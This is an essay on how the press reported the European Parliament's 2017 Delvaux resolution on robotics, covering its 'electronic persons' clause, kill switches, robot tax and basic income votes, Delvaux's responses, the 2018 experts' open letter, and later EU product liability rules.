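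## How the vote was reported, how Delvaux answered, and what came of the request

The press covered Delvaux's report in two bursts, after the committee vote of 12 January 2017 and again after the plenary vote of 16 February. In January the headlines were mostly about electronic persons and kill switches. By February they were about a robot tax and a basic income, even though Parliament had just kept the clause on electronic persons by only 28 votes.

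### January: personhood and kill switches

European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017), a reference page on the resolution, lists five headlines from 12 January:

- The Guardian: "Give robots 'personhood' status, EU committee argues"
- BBC News: "MEPs vote on robots' legal status - and if a kill switch is required"
- EurActiv: "MEPs want 'free cash' to address job-killer robots threat"
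- Politico: "MEPs fear the rise of the robots"
- Euronews: "MEPs demand EU-wide rules on robots and AI"

The Euronews headline is accurate, since the committee's main request was for an EU law. The Guardian and EurActiv headlines are imprecise. The committee had asked the Commission to consider electronic persons as one of several options, and had called for a debate that would include basic income, but it had not argued for either. The BBC correctly reported that the text contained a kill switch, though this was in a model licence for designers, not in the law the committee was requesting. Politico's headline reads more like a joke than a claim.

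The news agency AFP also led with the kill switches. In *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), it reported that members of Parliament had passed a resolution, when 21 members of one committee had voted on a text for the plenary. SpaceDaily's copy of the story, *Robots need kill switches warn Euro MPs*, also mentions millions of workers who "will inevitably lose their jobs", a prediction the committee had not made.

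Two other claims were false. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'* announced a vote nobody had planned, because the plenary could only ask the Commission to look into the idea. Euronews (2017) had an accurate headline but listed Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics among the "general principles proposed". The committee had mentioned the laws in a recital, but its own principles for researchers were different ones, such as beneficence and autonomy.

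In the Robohub op-ed *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), a roboticist called it "a great shame" that most reports had led with personhood, and thought the code of conduct for engineers mattered more.

### Where the "rights" came from

Several outlets went further and reported that the committee wanted robots to have rights. Ranger (2017) made the claim in a headline, *Robots need rights, and kill switches too, warn politicians*, and Gizmodo Australia called rights for robots "the biggest deal" in the report. The Russian broadcaster RT, in a story reposted as MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017), reported that the committee had approved a text proposing "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". TheJournal.ie's *Robots should be given legal status as 'electronic persons'* and The Irish Times' *Web Log* quoted the same words after the vote.

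The words were Delvaux's own, but they were out of date. She had used them in *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016) on 31 May 2016, more than seven months before the committee voted. The draft's obligations for robots included making good any damage they caused, and the version that reached the plenary kept only that one. The committee had also inserted "in the long run", which made the idea more remote, and dropped "smart" from "smart autonomous decisions", which if anything made it broader.

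According to Gènéthique's *European Parliament* (2017), published on 1 February, the committee adopted the new wording on 12 January as compromise amendment 47. A compromise amendment is a text that negotiators from several groups agree on to replace their competing proposals. The rights had therefore been removed from the report by 12 January, the day the headlines announced them.

Reporters had some excuse for relying on the draft, because Parliament did not table the final version until 27 January, about two weeks after most of these stories. Out-Law's *New rules for robots backed by European Parliament committee*, a story from a law firm's news service, told readers that the adopted text was not yet public and that it was using the draft, which it expected to be broadly similar. RT, however, presented the old wording as what the committee had approved. Gizmodo Australia evidently used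 the draft too, since it quoted a sentence on Asimov's laws that began "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware", an opening the committee had cut.

Ranger's headline was wrong even about the draft, in which Delvaux had only asked the Commission to consider the new status. But members of Parliament may themselves have encouraged the interest in rights. Flood (2017), in *European Parliament debates ethical questions around robots, AI*, listed the questions that members said needed an answer, including whether robots have rights "and if so, what are they?"

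### Critics who saw machines put on a par with people

Correcting the wording did not satisfy the critics. Gènéthique knew about the change and still ran its story under the headline "make robots the equals of men?" Its main complaint was that the report shifted responsibility from humans to robots.

In the plenary debate, Arne Gericke of ECR held up a pulp novel and said that the only difference between it and Delvaux's report was that the report was meant to become law. The European Parliament's record of the debate, titled in Hungarian *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), shows that he quoted the clause on electronic persons as if it were an instruction to create them. He also misnumbered it as paragraph 56, which places responsibility with a human. When Evelyn Regner challenged him, he made the narrower and more reasonable complaint that he did not want a car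 to acquire legal personality and its manufacturer to escape liability. Nobody in the debate had said that robots were equal to people in worth or in rights, but Marijana Petir urged members to vote for her amendments to show that they are not.

The most serious version of this criticism came from a study by the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans, which the Legal Affairs Committee itself had commissioned and Parliament published the week before the committee voted. Nevejans called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate", in a passage that Out-Law quoted at length. She argued that supporters of the idea had taken their picture of robots from novels and films. She feared that granting legal personality to something neither living nor conscious would blur the line between people and machines until humankind was "demoted to the rank of a machine". She also argued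 that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

The practical argument is the stronger of the two. Giving companies legal personality has not blurred the line between them and people, although some robots, unlike companies, have a face or a voice. The committee accepted Nevejans's alternative, since it asked for both insurance and a fund, but it also kept electronic persons on the list.

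### February: no robot tax, no basic income

Parliament titled its press release of 16 February "MEPs call for EU-wide liability rules", but most newspapers also reported what the plenary had rejected. The next day, Kirkpatrick (2017) reposted the Reuters story under the headline *European parliament calls for robot law, rejects robot tax*. A longer copy, Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017), adds that the International Federation of Robotics welcomed the result because it thought a tax would have hurt competitiveness and employment. The International Social Security Association (ISSA, 2017) indexed EurActiv's story of 16 February, which reported that the plenary had voted against a universal basic income. Information Age's *European politicians vote to regulate rise of robots* cited Politico for the rejection of both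 the tax and the basic income.

These reports were accurate about the call for legislation but imprecise about the rest. Members had rejected a suggestion to examine a tax and a call for a debate, not a tax or a basic income itself. New Atlas also wrote that the resolution had passed "comfortably", although it had cleared the treaty's threshold by only 20 votes. It reported that Delvaux was disappointed about the tax, but her statement was about the job market and the refusal of a debate.

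Others made plain mistakes. The Italian newspaper il manifesto, in *European Parliament no to basic income yes to rules for robots*, described the text as a Commission report, though Parliament was addressing it to the Commission. It also credited all 328 votes against the basic income debate to the EPP, ALDE and ECR, which had cast 272 of them. The most misleading error was in Science|Business' *Haunted by a future work shortage, Europe grapples with robots laws* (2017), which reported on 21 February that members had rejected legal status for robots, when Parliament had just voted to keep the idea.

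Personhood probably faded from the news because the two rejections were newer and a clause that survives unchanged rarely makes a headline, though this is a guess. Out-Law was an exception, still leading with personhood after the plenary and quoting Nevejans's study again.

### Delvaux's answers in 2017

Delvaux had addressed legal status before the committee voted, in an interview Parliament published on 12 January. EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots* carries the English version. Asked what legal status would mean in practice, she said that one option for self-learning robots was a limited "e-personality", "at least where compensation is concerned". It would be similar to what companies have, "but it is not for tomorrow". She said Europe now needed rules for the robots that would be on sale over the next ten to fifteen years.

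Later in the interview, when talking about care robots, she said people needed reminding that "robots are not human and will never be". A robot might seem to show empathy, she said, but could not feel it. She did not want robots that looked like people, as in Japan, and said nobody should ever think that a robot loved them.

Delvaux seems to have wanted to publicise other issues more than personhood. Her tweet after the committee vote, which RT reproduced, mentioned the debate on tax, social systems and basic income. In the S&D Group's *We cannot let the robot revolution lead to even greater inequality*, from the same day, she said politicians had to make sure that robots would "at all times serve humans".

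In early February, Parliament's Facebook followers asked Delvaux about robots' legal rights, among other things, and L24's *Seminar on robotics* (2017) records her reply that the legislation was meant to improve life for "humans, not robots". In the plenary on 15 February she repeated that the report did not call for legal personality, and ended by asking members to look at the question calmly, argue and listen before deciding.

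These answers deal well with the charge that Parliament wanted to give robots human rights, but not with the narrower objection that a legal person normally has some rights. As the World Economic Forum's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a 'person'?* (2017) explained that February, legal subjects are persons in law because they have both rights and duties. Delvaux's comparison with companies also implies some rights. An editor's note in the English version of her interview explains that corporate personality lets a firm "sue or be sued", and suing is a right.

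If a court ordered a delivery robot to pay €5,000 to a cyclist it had knocked over, the robot would need to own the money or have a claim on a fund, and somebody would need authority to defend it in court. These are rights. The phrase "specific rights and obligations" in the 2016 draft was therefore a fairly ordinary description of legal personality, and removing it did not resolve the issue of robots having rights. A law could have limited the robot's rights to holding a fund and answering claims. Delvaux may have had something like this in mind when she spoke of a "limited" e-personality, but she did not say in any of these answers which rights would come with it.

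The word "person" made Delvaux's job harder. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, suggested in IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* that anyone who puts that word in a draft is probably in trouble. The committee could have proposed much the same thing and caused far less alarm if it had written "robot compensation fund with its own legal status".

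### The open letter of April 2018

A year later, the Commission was preparing its first communication on artificial intelligence, and Nevejans feared it would include legal personality for robots. In a message to possible signatories, posted by the Lyon technology show SIDO (2018), she said she had written an open letter, modelled on Elon Musk's, "to fight against this drift". A signatory who explained the letter on RENFORCE Blog (2018) says it was written in March. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) gives 5 April as the date on the letter itself. Reports of the number of signatories range from 156 in TechSPARK to 220 in UP' Magazine, presumably because people kept signing.

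The signatories, who included roboticists, lawyers, doctors and ethicists, wanted EU rules for robots. They objected to electronic persons, a status they called "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) reported. They made both technical and legal arguments:

- Parliament had started from the mistaken belief that liability for damage by autonomous robots would be impossible to prove.
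- It had overestimated what robots can do and had only "a superficial understanding" of their unpredictability and capacity to learn, in words that The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quoted.
- Legal status for robots could come into conflict with human rights.
- Companies were a poor model, because a company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it.

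The argument about companies concerns the core of Delvaux's case. A robot would also have people behind it, such as its owner, its manufacturer and whoever paid into its fund. But a company's directors decide what it does and answer for it in court, while the committee was concerned with robots whose decisions nobody directs. The signatories had identified a real gap, because the clause did not settle who would represent such a robot.

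They also blamed science fiction and sensational press announcements for distorting how people saw robots. Their complaint was about hype over what robots can do, not newspaper coverage of Parliament's vote. Some coverage of the letter repeated the errors of January 2017. TechSPARK wrote that a Parliament report had said robots "should be granted" electronic personalities. The Irish Times wrote that the status would shift responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot, though the clause had left that open.

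Delvaux replied in a press release on 13 April. She said that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status, according to Hansens's Agence Europe report, *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human*. She accused the experts of reading only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had apparently contributed to the work behind it. She added that she personally preferred the risk-management model of liability.

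She was right that the resolution only asked for the idea to be studied. But the signatories were trying to influence the Commission's next document, and her reply did not address their reasons for ruling the idea out altogether.

She said more in an interview of 19 April, Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018). She said the idea had come from several experts, including Andrea Bertolini of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa and the Paris lawyer Alain Bensoussan. If a robot was so autonomous that nobody could be held liable for an accident, she explained, its e-personality could be used to raise a fund for the victims. That is narrower than the clause Parliament adopted. She attributed part of the criticism to a misunderstanding of the legal concept. She also said that consumer associations and experts had objected that companies might escape responsibility for their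 products and take bigger risks, and she did not try to rebut this. Her favourite option "so far" was risk management.

It is hard to tell whether Delvaux had changed her mind. In January 2017 she had described strict liability and risk management without choosing between them, and had left e-personality for later, which fits her claim that it was never her preference. But she had put electronic persons with rights into the 2016 draft. By May 2018 she had moved on to the subject she had stressed all along. In *Touchy about Technology* (Standaert, 2018), she talked mainly about jobs, education and how the left should think about robots.

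### What became of the request

Parltrack lists the Commission's formal reply to the resolution as SP(2017)310. The Commission did not propose the directive Parliament had asked for, and by April 2018 Delvaux no longer expected a proposal before the 2019 elections. The Commission's communication on artificial intelligence, published on 25 April 2018, contained no plan for electronic persons.

Parliament itself abandoned the idea in October 2020. Axel Voss, who had been the EPP's legal affairs spokesman in 2017, drafted a new request for liability rules, which Parltrack lists as 2020/2014(INL). In it, Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

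In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The EU replaced the 1985 Product Liability Directive, whose gaps had been the committee's starting point. The new directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier ones. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale, and they can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Someone knocked down by a care robot that had learned a dangerous movement would therefore have a better chance of winning a claim against the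 manufacturer. The directive does not require owners or producers to insure their robots, and it does not make robots themselves liable.
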